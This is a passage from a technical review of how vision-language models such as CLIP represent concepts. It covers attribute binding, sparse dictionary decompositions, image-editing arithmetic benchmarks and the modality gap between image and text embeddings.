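In another experiment, the researchers subtracted either the concept vectors or the object vectors from each scene's embedding and trained new linear probes on what was left.

| What they subtracted | Text: concepts | Text: objects | Images: concepts | Images: objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Concept vectors | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
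| Object vectors | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Subtracting the vectors of the wrong objects or concepts had little effect on accuracy, which stayed at 0.86 or above. The researchers conclude that the probes succeed because of the object vectors.

The method almost guarantees half of this result. An object's vector is the average of the scenes that contain it, so subtracting that vector leaves every object with nearly the same average. A linear probe relies on differences between averages, so without them it does little better than chance. The same is true of concepts, which is why accuracy also drops sharply in an untrained network.

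Objects remain recognisable after the concepts are removed, which wouldn't happen if the embeddings were pure sums of concepts. But object accuracy also falls only slightly for the untrained image encoder, from 0.71 to 0.66, so for images this pattern doesn't depend on training. For text, the untrained encoder's accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.26, whereas the trained encoder's hardly changed.

### Rules for new objects

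"Red cube" has its own vector, but the model may have built it by a general rule, or it may have a separate, unrelated vector for every combination. The linear probes of Koishigarina and colleagues can't distinguish between these possibilities. They were tested on new scenes, but a probe for the cube's colour can only learn to output "red" if its training data includes red cubes.

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, researchers trained a small neural network to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its colours and shapes. They withheld some objects from training, such as every red cube, then had the network predict the embeddings of scenes made only of withheld objects. At best, single concepts could be recognised from the predicted embeddings 97% of the time for images and 100% for captions, but objects only 17% and 21% of the time. Two other kinds of predictor did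 no better. The researchers infer that CLIP combines concepts into objects in such a complicated way that its image and text encoders are unlikely to learn the same method, which would explain why image and caption embeddings don't match for new combinations.

They then trained CLIP-style models from scratch on artificial scenes represented as sequences of symbols. The wrong answers in training included objects with swapped attributes, so this training, unlike CLIP's, rewarded binding directly.

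With enough variety in the data, the models recognised objects they had never seen. When there were 400 possible objects, the models needed to see about half of them in training. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. With 125,000 possible objects, the largest setting, accuracy jumped from below chance to almost perfect as the share seen in training rose from 30% to 40%. Models that took pixels as input gave similar results.

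#### How multiplication keeps the pairing

The models that generalised had embeddings that a multiplicative rule described well. The simplest such rule adds a product to the sum of concepts:

$$z_{c,s} = a_c + b_s + p_c \odot q_s,$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates. To see why the product helps, take a single coordinate and let p be 2 for red and 3 for blue, and q be 5 for cube and 7 for sphere. A red cube and a blue sphere give 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31, while a blue cube and a red sphere give 3 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 29. In general, the two scenes differ by

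$$(p_{red} - p_{blue}) \odot (q_{cube} - q_{sphere}).$$

This rule also extends to new objects. If the model has learned $p_{red}$ from red spheres and $q_{cube}$ from blue cubes, it can compute the product for a red cube without having been trained on one. The parts still determine the vector for "red cube", even though it is not their sum.

The researchers compared three rules on scenes of withheld objects. Object recognition failed with a sum of concepts, improved when a product of each object's concepts was added, and was best with a single product of all the concepts in both objects. This last rule does not treat a scene as a sum of separate objects. Among about 500 trained models, those that recognised new objects better also fitted this rule better. When the researchers fitted the same rule to CLIP and DINOv2, object recognition stayed near zero.

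However, the comparison with CLIP is not quite fair. The image datasets had only 24 to 96 possible objects and the captions had 100, compared with 400 to 125,000 in the artificial scenes. A predictor trained on half of 24 objects has few examples to learn any rule for combining colour and shape from. CLIP was also trained on web captions, where many other properties vary.

Huang and colleagues' results also suggest that DINOv2's representations of different combinations are partly related. A quadratic probe that used the same "red" weights for every red object and the same "square" weights for every square still recovered about 10.1 bits of pairing information, four-fifths of what a probe with separate weights for each object recovered. Much of the pairing can therefore be recovered with one multiplicative rule, although no simple rule has yet predicted the embeddings themselves. The probe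 was trained on every kind of object, so the result doesn't show that it generalises to new ones.

### Whether cosine similarity rules binding out

Kang and colleagues argue that CLIP's failure to bind attributes to objects is unavoidable. They list conditions for an ideal space of unit-length embeddings compared by cosine similarity, and claim to prove that no space can both represent the basic content of images and bind attributes.

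- An image of two objects should be close to each object's own embedding and far from all others. Kang and colleagues choose the embedding that maximises the total of these similarities, which gives the sum of the two object embeddings, scaled to length 1.
- Giving object x the attribute a should move its embedding slightly towards the text embedding of that attribute. They write this as $i(x_a) = (1-\delta)\,i(x) + p\,t(a)$, where i and t are image and text embeddings, δ is small, and p is the same for any two objects that are equally related to the attribute.
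- Adding the embeddings of x with a and y with b gives $(1-\delta)(i(x) + i(y)) + p\,t(a) + q\,t(b)$. Swapping the attributes gives the same sum, so the two scenes are indistinguishable.

The last step repeats the swap proof and depends on the second step. If "red" adds exactly the same vector to cubes and spheres, the embedding can't contain any information about which color belongs to which object. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that assuming this is strong. They check the assumption by adding random noise to the embeddings, and report that the two scenes still have a cosine of about 1.

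But their own condition for binding requires only that the cosine be less than 1, and noise alone is enough to meet this condition. More importantly, whatever is specific to a red cube can be a fixed vector rather than noise, present in the embeddings of every image of a red cube and every matching caption.

A small example shows that such a space exists. Give every object, every attribute and every combination its own direction, all perpendicular to one another. Let the embedding of object x with attribute a be

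$$e_x + \tfrac{1}{2}\,t_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,w_{x,a},$$

scaled to length 1, and let scenes be scaled sums of their objects, as Kang and colleagues require. Use the same vectors for captions. The red cube and blue sphere scene then has a cosine of 2.5/3, or 0.83, with the swapped scene. Its cosine is 0.71 with the caption "red cube" and 0.59 with "blue cube". It also has positive cosines with "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere", and a cosine of zero with any colour or shape that isn't there. This space meets Kang and colleagues' conditions for both content and binding. The only premise it drops is that an attribute adds the same vector to every object.

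*How can embedding models bind concepts?* makes the same point with trained models, and presents its results as a reply to the claim that recognising concepts and recognising objects are at odds. Its models compare embeddings by cosine similarity and learn to do both, including for new objects, but only in artificial scenes of up to two objects. The researchers tested object recognition against swapped alternatives, not against every possible object. The reply doesn't address Kang and colleagues' separate arguments about spatial relations and negation.

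The impossibility argument holds only for a space in which each attribute adds the same vector to every object. Such a space can't bind attributes to objects, and CLIP's embeddings are close enough to this that the comparison between images and captions fails. Kang and colleagues also claim that neither retraining CLIP nor applying a new projection to its embeddings could solve the problem. The linear map of Koishigarina and colleagues is evidence against this, since it improved binding without changing the encoders.

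Kang and colleagues propose keeping more than one vector per input. They compute the cosine between every word token and every image patch, then train a small network to evaluate the resulting grid of scores. This method scored 40% on the four-way binding test, up from CLIP's 20% to 22% but still far from reliable. The improvement fits Huang and colleagues' finding that patch vectors hold most of the pairing information that the summary vector lacks.

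## Splitting an embedding into many concept directions

Like GRACE, several other methods need no labelled grid. They search a large dictionary of vectors for the few that add up to a single embedding. The dictionary can consist of word embeddings, or a small network can learn it.

### A dictionary of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, take the dictionary from language. Their method, SpLiCE, has four steps:

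1. Embed the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large set of web captions. Leave out near-duplicates, and phrases whose embedding is close to the average of their two words.
2. Subtract the mean image embedding from the image's embedding and the mean word embedding from each word's, then scale everything back to length 1. Otherwise the modality gap would keep sums of words away from the images.
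3. Find a non-negative weight for each word, with most weights at zero.
4. Add up the weighted words, put the image mean back and scale to length 1.

The third step minimises

$$\|Cw - z\|^2 + 2\lambda \sum_j w_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0,$$

where z is the centred image embedding, the columns of C are the word vectors and w holds the weights. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second charges for every bit of weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because few words have a meaningful opposite ("minus tiger" isn't a concept). With λ between 0.2 and 0.3, an image typically gets 5 to 20 words.

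Suppose that "wet" is (1, 0), "dog" is (0, 1), and both "wet dog" and the image are (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.25, the best decomposition is "wet dog" alone, with a weight of 0.75. But SpLiCE would leave this phrase out of the dictionary because it is so close to the average of its words. Without it, the best decomposition is 0.35 "wet" plus 0.55 "dog", which still has a cosine of 0.997 with the image. The number of concepts found in the same embedding therefore depends on the dictionary.

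The words often describe the pictures. In CIFAR-100, a standard set of small labelled photographs, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while the class "man" had no similar concepts. Bhalla and colleagues looked through the photographs and found that at least 70 of the 600 women were in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

Splitting an embedding into concepts loses much of it, however. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on ImageNet with a small CLIP model. Accuracy, averaged over two groups of classes, was 53% for CLIP and 30% for SpLiCE. The paper's own method, which learns a projection onto concept words and doesn't require sparsity, reached 48%. Putting more weight on matching CLIP's predictions during training raised its accuracy but introduced unrelated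 concepts into the explanations.

### A learned dictionary

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from the embeddings. Its encoder multiplies an embedding a by a matrix W, adds a vector b and keeps only the largest positive results, which become the coefficients z. Its decoder adds up the dictionary directions with these coefficients. Training adjusts W, b and the dictionary D to minimise the total squared error over all embeddings:

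$$\sum \|a - zD\|^2, \qquad z = \mathrm{Top}_k(aW + b).$$

Here $\mathrm{Top}_k$ sets all but the k largest entries to zero. The objective doesn't use words or human concepts, so people have to name each direction afterwards, usually by looking at the images with the highest coefficients for it.

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained such autoencoders on 600,000 image and caption embeddings from each of four models, including CLIP and SigLIP. The autoencoders reconstructed the embeddings better than an older factorisation method did at equal sparsity. Common directions corresponded to concepts such as "red" or "two women", and rare ones to concepts such as yaks. Most directions were active almost only for images or almost only for texts.

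Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings from different random starting points to see which directions recur. They paired the 4,096 directions of any two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, but the average similarity was only 0.16. However, 512 directions carried about 99% of the total coefficient weight, and the similarity was 0.92 when they compared only the 512 most used directions from each run.

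These two figures imply that the other 3,584 directions had an average similarity of at most about 0.05, no higher than that of unrelated directions. Most of the dictionary therefore depends on the particular training run. The heavily used directions were stable across runs, and they also stayed much the same when Papadimitriou and colleagues changed the ratio of images to captions from 5:1 to 1:5.

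Similar directions could still behave differently, because the encoder also determines when each one is active. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on patch vectors inside SigLIP and DINOv2. Li subtracted one direction's contribution at a given layer, ran the rest of the network and recorded the change in its output. Li then did the same with the matching direction from a second autoencoder. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. For comparison, Li also trained autoencoders whose dictionary directions stayed random.

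| Layer | Unexplained variance: learned / random directions | Active directions per vector: learned / random | Matched pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 10.5% / 18.5% | 552 / 1,177 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 9.6% / 14.0% | 223 / 929 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary | 4.5% / 10.7% | 76 / 389 | 70% |

No learned direction passed when Li matched it with one from a random dictionary, so the passes aren't due to chance. But in two of the three settings, most directions had no counterpart with the same effect. To test whether the second autoencoder had split each direction into several, Li fitted a weighted combination of all the second autoencoder's directions. This raised the number of passes on SigLIP only from 1,057 to 1,104 out of 2,560.

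### Raising and removing a concept

Steering means changing one coefficient and observing the output. In informal experiments with image generators that accept CLIP image embeddings, raising or lowering the coefficient of a fog direction thickens or thins the fog, and lowering an animal's coefficient shrinks the animal until it disappears. These images suggest that the directions control visible content, but they don't show how often steering works.

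When CLIP is used to evaluate edits to its own embeddings, part of the result is guaranteed. Adding α times a direction d to an embedding changes its dot product with a text vector t by $\alpha\, d \cdot t$. If d is the centred embedding of "glasses", the score for a caption about glasses is almost certain to rise, so the changes in scores for other captions are more informative.

Bhalla and colleagues measured both by removing a concept from embeddings of celebrity photographs. They set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero and reclassified the reconstructed embeddings. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender fell only from 97% to 96%. The edit was therefore selective, but it didn't remove all the information about glasses, presumably because related words still carried some of it.

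*Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds sparsity into CLIP's own training instead of decomposing the embeddings afterwards. It also demonstrates steering in a model that generates text from images. CLIP's training used the sparse coordinates themselves to match images with captions, so they can't be artifacts of a second network. But this isn't evidence about the directions in an ordinary CLIP model.

### A test for preferred axes

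In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) ask whether some axes describe the embeddings better than others. If the embeddings were noise spread evenly in all directions, every set of axes would describe them equally well, and any "concepts" would be arbitrary. If many images lie along a few directions, axes that follow those directions describe them better.

Their test expresses each image by its coordinates along the main directions of variation, scaled so that every direction counts equally. It then applies a separate random rotation to each image's coordinates, which destroys any shared axes. It compares the real data with many of these scrambled copies on two measures of how strongly the points concentrate along axes. ImageNet photographs differed clearly from their scrambled copies, but images of pure noise did not (p-values of 0.62 and 0.81).

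This tests the embeddings as a whole for stability under rotation, not across training runs. It doesn't validate individual concepts, and a few tight clusters of similar images would also pass it.

Zhao and colleagues find the axes with Varimax, an old technique from factor analysis that rotates the main directions until each image has a few large coordinates and many near zero. They prove that the best rotation is unique, apart from the order and signs of the axes, if the concepts vary independently and most are weak in most images but occasionally very strong. Concepts in real photographs don't vary independently; boats, for example, usually appear with water.

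The axes can still be useful. On Waterbirds, the dataset of birds on mismatched backgrounds, removing the axes that encoded backgrounds raised accuracy on the hardest group from 38% to 61%. The axes' meanings are less clear. One randomly chosen axis matched pictures of screws, but the descriptions that matched it best were about drumsticks, bassoon reeds, pencils and screwdrivers, so it may represent long thin objects.

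Zhao and colleagues also do arithmetic on these concepts. They take the vector for a group of dogs, subtract the one for a single dog and add the one for a bird. The images and descriptions that score highest against the result are of groups of birds.

This resembles the word analogies but can't work in the same way, because Varimax makes all the concept vectors perpendicular. The "group of dogs" vector has no component along "dog" for the subtraction to cancel. If the dictionary also had a vector for "group of birds", its cosine with the result would be zero. The sum ranks images by their group-of-dogs score, minus their dog score, plus their bird score. This is a single example, and it lacks the controls that proved necessary for words, such as ranking the images by the bird vector alone.

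### Many dictionaries fit equally well

Any set of directions can be rotated without changing the reconstruction, provided that one adjusts the coefficients to match. If R is a rotation, then

$$(zR^\top)(RD) = zD.$$

Directions rotated with varimax and the unrotated ones reconstruct every embedding equally well, though only one set may look interpretable. Requiring sparse, positive coefficients rules out most rotations, but it may not identify the true concepts.

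Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using artificial data with known features. They created 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them to make each example. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

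Unequal frequencies explain part of this gap, since the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity in this setup. But when all the features were equally common, the same three types still explained about 67% and recovered almost none of the features. The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of coefficients for every example, recovered 99.9% of them, so it was possible to find the right dictionary. A good reconstruction was not a reliable sign that an autoencoder had found it.

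Another problem with a dictionary of words is that it returns words whatever the embedding contains. In *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) applied SpLiCE to text embeddings before and after an optimiser tuned the prompt to classify images better. For satellite pictures of crop land, "farmland" and "crops" ranked highly before tuning, and "defend" and "baseman" ranked highly afterwards. Kamiya and colleagues note that correlated words can replace one another in the solution, so some of these changes may come from SpLiCE rather than the tuning. They also needed about 450 words to reach a cosine of 0.98 with the tuned embeddings, which is too many for a readable explanation.

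Zhao and colleagues prove that a fixed vocabulary causes reconstruction errors if no weighted combination of its words can express the true concepts. This probably doesn't explain SpLiCE's errors, because its 15,000 word vectors almost certainly span all 512 dimensions. Those errors come from allowing only a few words, each with a positive weight.

A good reconstruction is weak evidence that the directions used are meaningful. There are about $10^{35}$ ways to choose ten directions from 15,000, so some choice will fit fairly well even if the directions mean nothing. Bhalla and colleagues compared a dictionary of words with one of random vectors and found that the cosine between original and reconstruction was often no better with words. Zero-shot accuracy, however, was far better with words. They infer that the words capture the meaning and leave out other details, such as lighting. Their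 inference is reasonable, although word vectors have an advantage in the accuracy test because the classifier also consists of text embeddings.

The results are less reassuring for learned dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models while keeping either the directions or the activation patterns at or near their random starting values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on editing, while normal ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. One of these controls is rather lenient because it lets each direction move until its cosine with the starting value is 0.8, which leaves room for a cosine of 0.6 with something learned. Still, high scores on these measures don't require a fully learned dictionary.

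The best reply is to use stricter measures. In Li's experiment on SigLIP, random directions explained nearly as much variance as learned ones, but four times as many had to be active, and their effects never matched. Directions that are heavily used, recur across training runs and have the same effect when removed are good candidates for structure in the model, but they make up only a small part of a typical dictionary.

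### Mixtures instead of free sums

Sparse autoencoders assume that a concept is a direction along which an embedding can move any distance. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose a different geometry, in which concepts are landmarks and the regions between them. The landmarks come in groups, such as animals, colours and textures. Each vector is a sum with one term per active group, and each term is a weighted average of that group's landmarks:

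$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j \in T_i} z_j a_j, \qquad z_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j \in T_i} z_j = 1.$$

Here S is the set of active groups, $T_i$ lists the landmarks in group i, and $a_j$ is a landmark. The average must lie within the region that the landmarks enclose (their convex hull). For example, an animal's embedding can be halfway between the rabbit and fox landmarks, but it can't be more rabbit-like than the rabbit landmark. A free sum can fall outside this region because its weights aren't restricted in this way.

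The idea has some basis in how transformers work. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer adds up the outputs of its heads. But a transformer has other components, so the final vectors may not have the same form.

Fel and colleagues studied patch vectors from DINOv2, not CLIP embeddings, and call their evidence preliminary. They found that straight lines between two patch vectors quickly leave the region where real ones lie. Paths through a network of neighbouring vectors stay close to that region, which is unsurprising because they run from one real vector to the next. Fel and colleagues also reconstructed an image's patches from mixtures of only ten landmarks as well as a sparse autoencoder did, but they fitted the landmarks to each image separately, whereas the autoencoder used one dictionary for all images.

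Fel and colleagues prove that their account also has the problem of non-uniqueness. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of two triangles but also of three line segments, so the same set of vectors could come from two groups of three landmarks or from three groups of two. They suggest using attention weights from earlier layers to decide between such alternatives.

Grids of compounds can't distinguish mixtures from free sums. If every object is fully red or fully blue and fully a cube or a sphere, each embedding is exactly the sum of one colour landmark and one shape landmark, so it fits both accounts. The two accounts differ on intermediate and extreme cases.

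- **Competition within a group.** In a mixture, raising the weight of red must lower the weights of other colours. In a free sum, red and blue can both be high. Objects with several colours would be a fair test, because single-coloured ones make the weights compete anyway.
- **A common end point.** If concepts are landmarks, the best edit moves every embedding to the same point within its group, so the size of the step depends on where it starts. If they are directions, adding the same vector should work equally well from any starting point. One could compare the two edits over many images.
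- **Overshooting.** Fel and colleagues predict that steering helps only until the vector reaches the landmark, and that pushing further takes it off-distribution.

The last test needs care in CLIP's pooled space, where embeddings have length 1. If we add α times a perpendicular unit direction to an embedding and rescale to length 1, the cosine with that direction is $\alpha/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, which is 0.71 for α = 1 and 0.98 for α = 5, so the effect levels off even if concepts are pure directions. It would be better to measure whether an independent classifier recognises the concept in the resulting output, and whether its accuracy falls again when α is too large.

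## Editing images with text differences, and the gap between the two modalities

In a CLIP-style model, the direction for an edit can come from a pair of words. To get from a picture of a cat to one of a dog, one adds the difference between the text embeddings of "dog" and "cat" to the picture's embedding:

$$q = u + \lambda\,(t_{dog} - t_{cat}).$$

Here u is the image embedding and λ sets the strength of the edit. The result, q, is a vector, so one retrieves the image whose embedding has the highest cosine with it. This is the word-analogy rule with texts on one side of the parallelogram and images on the other. It is a harder test than word analogies because the same displacement has to represent the same change in the outputs of two separate encoders.

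### The SIMAT benchmark

*Embedding Arithmetic of Multimodal Queries for Image Retrieval* (Couairon, Douze and colleagues, 2021) introduced SIMAT, a benchmark that measures how often such edits work. It has 5,989 images cropped from photographs, each labelled with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "man, sitting on, chair". Each of its 17,996 queries changes one of the three, for example from "man" to "woman". For every query, the collection includes images labelled with the new combination.

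A separate model, OSCAR, is used to evaluate the results. It takes an image and a caption together and estimates the probability that the caption fits. An edit counts as successful if OSCAR gives the target caption ("A woman sitting on a chair") a probability above 50% for the retrieved image. Common edits are given less weight in the final score so that they don't dominate it.

The search excludes the source image, which would always score zero because Couairon and colleagues kept only queries for which OSCAR gave the target caption less than 10% on that image. The exclusion can therefore only raise the score, just as excluding the query words raised scores for word analogies. Couairon and colleagues report that it helped, but not by how much.

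| Method (CLIP without fine-tuning) | Best match succeeds | One of the five best succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Image plus text difference, λ = 1 | 15.9% | 39.2% |
| Image plus text difference, λ = 3 | 35.4% | 67.6% |
| Nearest caption plus text difference | 39.7% | 71.0% |
| Target caption alone | 65.9% | 95.6% |

The last row is a practical ceiling: it shows how often CLIP finds a suitable image when given the full description of the target. In the third row, the benchmark caption closest to the source image replaces the image before the arithmetic. This works slightly better than editing the image embedding, even though a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. However, it has the advantage of choosing from 645 captions that match the benchmark's own labels.

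### Why longer steps work better

The same reasoning as for word analogies explains the effect of λ. Let d be the text difference and v the embedding of an image that shows the intended result. If d is as long as v − u, then v has a higher cosine with q than the source image u does when

$$\cos(d,\; v-u) > \frac{1}{2\lambda}.$$

With λ = 1, the cosine has to exceed the familiar threshold of 0.5, but with λ = 3 it only has to exceed 0.17. SIMAT excludes the source image itself, but other pictures that closely resemble it can rank above the target in much the same way. The large improvement at λ = 3 therefore suggests that text differences point only roughly in the same direction as the matching image differences. However, the source image has less influence on q as λ grows, so if λ is too large, the search may return any dog instead of a dog sitting on the same grass as the cat.

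Couairon and colleagues then trained a linear map on top of each encoder, using captioned photographs from COCO, a standard dataset. With a temperature of 0.1 during this training, 48.2% of edits succeeded at λ = 1, compared with a ceiling of 75.4% for the same model. The encoders didn't change, so the maps could only rearrange information that the embeddings already contained. Matching images with captions, CLIP's main task, worked best at a temperature of 0.01, the value CLIP reaches in its own training, so the settings that suit that task differ from those that suit arithmetic.

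More additive text embeddings improved caption edits but not image edits. When Couairon and colleagues replaced CLIP's text encoder with FastText, which represents a sentence as a weighted sum of word vectors, the success rate for caption edits rose from 82.4% to 94.4%, but the score for images stayed about the same, at 47.5%. The difficulty seems to lie in transferring the differences from text to images.

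Averaging raised the score to 53.5% at λ = 1.5. This method replaces the difference between two single words with the average difference over all pairs of captions in which one word replaces the other, much as ideal words average over contexts. The captions came from SIMAT itself, though, so this isn't a fair test result. Without a reported score for adding only the new word, it is also unclear how much the subtraction contributes.

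### ZeroCap: arithmetic with a written answer

Another early demonstration, *ZeroCap* (Tewel, Shalev and colleagues, 2021), does arithmetic on image embeddings and produces text. The language model GPT-2 writes a short sentence word by word, while CLIP steers it towards words that match a given vector. The vector can be the embedding of one image or the result of adding and subtracting several. For example, a picture of Barack Obama minus the American flag plus the German flag gave "Angela Merkel". Subtracting a photograph of an aeroplane from a caricature of one gave "A caricature illustration".

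The differences don't always make sense in both directions. Going from a skateboard to a skateboarding tournament gave "The event", but the reverse gave "schematic fossil view". This may be because there is a word for what the tournament adds but none for its absence.

Tewel and colleagues also tested 320 relations of five types: buildings, foods and leaders paired with countries, countries with capitals, and chief executives with companies. For example, they might subtract a picture of sushi from a picture for Japan, add a picture of pizza, and check whether "Italy" appears among the first five words. The correct answer appeared in 28% to 33% of cases, depending on the type of relation. ClipCap, a captioning system that also uses CLIP and GPT-2, scored between 0% and 24%.

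The comparison with ClipCap doesn't show that the arithmetic is responsible. ClipCap was trained on COCO captions, which rarely name countries or companies, and had never received a difference vector as input. A better control would be to caption the pizza image without adding the difference vector, as in Linzen's tests of word analogies, because CLIP and GPT-2 may produce "Italy" from a picture of pizza anyway.

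### Why images and texts lie apart

Edits that combine images with texts also have to deal with the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured it in CLIP using 5,000 photographs and their captions. The mean image embedding and the mean text embedding were 0.82 apart, a large distance between averages of vectors of length 1.

Liang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the encoders' random initial weights. An encoder with random weights places all its inputs in a narrow cone. In an untrained image network, pairs of embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Encoders with different random weights produce different cones even for the same inputs, so image and text embeddings are already separated when training begins.

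Training preserves the separation between image and text embeddings. Two models were trained on COCO, one from an ordinary random start and one whose text embeddings were first rotated onto the image embeddings. The distance between the mean image and text embeddings went from 1.19 to 1.30 in the randomly started model and from 0.04 to 0.75 in the rotated one. The size of the gap therefore depends on both the starting point and the training.

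At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, moving the image and text embeddings closer together increased the loss, but this effect gradually disappeared at higher temperatures. Fine-tuning CLIP at a temperature of 0.1 or more greatly reduced or closed the gap. A temperature of 0.1 also worked best for SIMAT edits, so a smaller gap may have helped them, although Couairon and colleagues didn't measure the gap.

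Later papers dispute this account. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) trained two copies of an image encoder to match 2,048 images with themselves, starting with overlapping embeddings. After training, a linear classifier could identify with perfect accuracy which encoder had produced an embedding. The contrastive loss can therefore separate the embeddings of two encoders even when there is only one modality and every pair matches exactly. But the mean embeddings of the two encoders were only 0.06 apart, less than a tenth of the distance in CLIP, so the experiment leaves most of CLIP's gap unexplained.

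In *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) prove that cones alone can't cause a lasting gap. With unlimited data and the lowest possible loss, the two cones would end up centred on the same direction. But if image and text embeddings have collapsed into two different hyperplanes (flat subspaces with one dimension fewer than the whole space), the lowest loss leaves a gap equal to the smallest angle the hyperplanes can form. CLIP's embeddings leave some dimensions unused, which fits this explanation, but real training doesn't reach the lowest possible loss.

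*On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) hypothesizes that the gap arises because the loss compares images only with texts, never with other images. Training could then easily lower the scores of wrong pairs by pushing all images away from all texts. But the loss depends only on differences between scores, so lowering every score equally does not reduce the loss. On its own, the hypothesis is a better explanation of why training would leave a gap in place than of why it would create one.

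Another proposed cause of the gap is that captions contain less information than images. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) argues against this with a minimal case in which two images share one caption. The loss is lowest when all three embeddings coincide, which leaves no gap. This case is much simpler than a real training set, and the cause of the gap remains unsettled.

### What subtraction cancels

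Subtracting one text from another removes part of the problem, whatever the cause. Write each embedding as the mean of its modality plus a remainder, $u = m_I + r_u$ for an image and $t = m_T + r_t$ for a text. Then

$$u + \lambda\,(t_{dog} - t_{cat}) = m_I + r_u + \lambda\,(r_{dog} - r_{cat}).$$

When the difference between two captions is added to an image, the text mean cancels and the image mean remains, so the constant part of the gap doesn't pull the result towards the texts. In ZeroCap's sums of three images, two copies of the image mean cancel in the same way and one remains. Adding a single caption without subtracting another leaves the text mean in the sum.

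Subtracting each modality's mean doesn't make an image's embedding match its caption's. In *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026), this step reduced the distance between the means by 97%, from 0.686 to 0.020, but an image and its own caption still had an average cosine similarity of only 0.315.

This figure gives a rough idea of how well text differences transfer to images. If unrelated remainders are about perpendicular, then for two random image–caption pairs, the difference between the captions and the difference between the images also have a cosine of about 0.3. That is below the threshold of 0.5 for λ = 1 but above the threshold of 0.17 for λ = 3, which is consistent with the SIMAT scores. This estimate is for whole captions and may not hold for differences between single words.

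Some of the mismatch is probably information that only one modality contains, such as a photograph's camera angle and lighting or a caption's writing style. In models that match sounds with texts, *COMET* (2026) finds that what remains after removing the means has meaningful structure.

The gap isn't quite constant either. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other along the line between their means and tested zero-shot classification on ten datasets. Accuracy improved at first and then fell, because the model began to assign too many images to a few classes, mostly those whose text embeddings lay furthest from the images along that line. The rank correlation between a class's position and the number of predictions it gained averaged 0.80. The shift could not have favoured some classes like this if all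 class names had the same position along the line, so the difference between two texts can still contain a component along the gap.

How much such a component matters depends on what one does with the vector. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) makes this point in general terms: the effect of the gap depends on what a task holds fixed and what it varies. In image retrieval, the query q is fixed and only the candidate images vary. The ranking of two images depends on the sign of

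$$q\cdot v_1 - q\cdot v_2 = q\cdot(v_1 - v_2),$$

so a text-specific component in q has no effect if it is perpendicular to the differences between images. An edit can therefore retrieve the right picture even if q lies far from every real image embedding. This is less reassuring when q is the input to an image generator that learned from real embeddings.

### Edits restricted to shared directions

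Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, try to remove the text-specific content from an edit. They trained sparse autoencoders on a million embeddings from each of six CLIP-style models. Papadimitriou and colleagues had found that ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to learn separate directions for images and texts, so Dhimoïla and colleagues added a small training term that favors using the same directions for an image and its caption.

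This could in principle create shared directions that don't exist in the model, so they tested the method on artificial data with known directions. When the two modalities had no identical directions, the extra term made almost no difference. When they did have identical directions, it raised the average match between the learned and true activation patterns from 0.29 to 0.52, a clear improvement but still far from full recovery.

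Each direction then gets a score for how much of its activity comes from images:

$$\mu_k = \frac{E_k^{img}}{E_k^{img} + E_k^{txt}},$$

where $E_k$ is the average squared coefficient of direction k in that modality. They count a direction as shared if $\mu_k$ is between 0.05 and 0.95, which is a generous range, but most scores were close to 0, 0.5 or 1. Most directions were shared. A few very strong ones belonged to a single modality and were nearly parallel to one another, so they acted much like a constant offset.

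Removing all single-modality directions reduced the distance between CLIP's image and text means from 0.72 to 0.04. Unlike subtracting the means, it also brought the two distributions closer together overall. Accuracy at matching images with captions fell by at most two percentage points for five of the models, but from 88% to 76% for the smallest CLIP model. Dhimoïla and colleagues describe the removal as harmless to performance, but the larger drop means that some of the removed directions must have carried information shared by both modalities.

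The experiments used FashionIQ, a dataset of clothing photographs in which a short caption, such as "is not red but blue", describes how a target image differs from a source image. The ordinary edit adds the caption's embedding to the source image's embedding, while the restricted edit adds only the shared directions of the caption's embedding. Neither edit subtracts one text embedding from another, so the ordinary edit also adds the full mean of the text embeddings.

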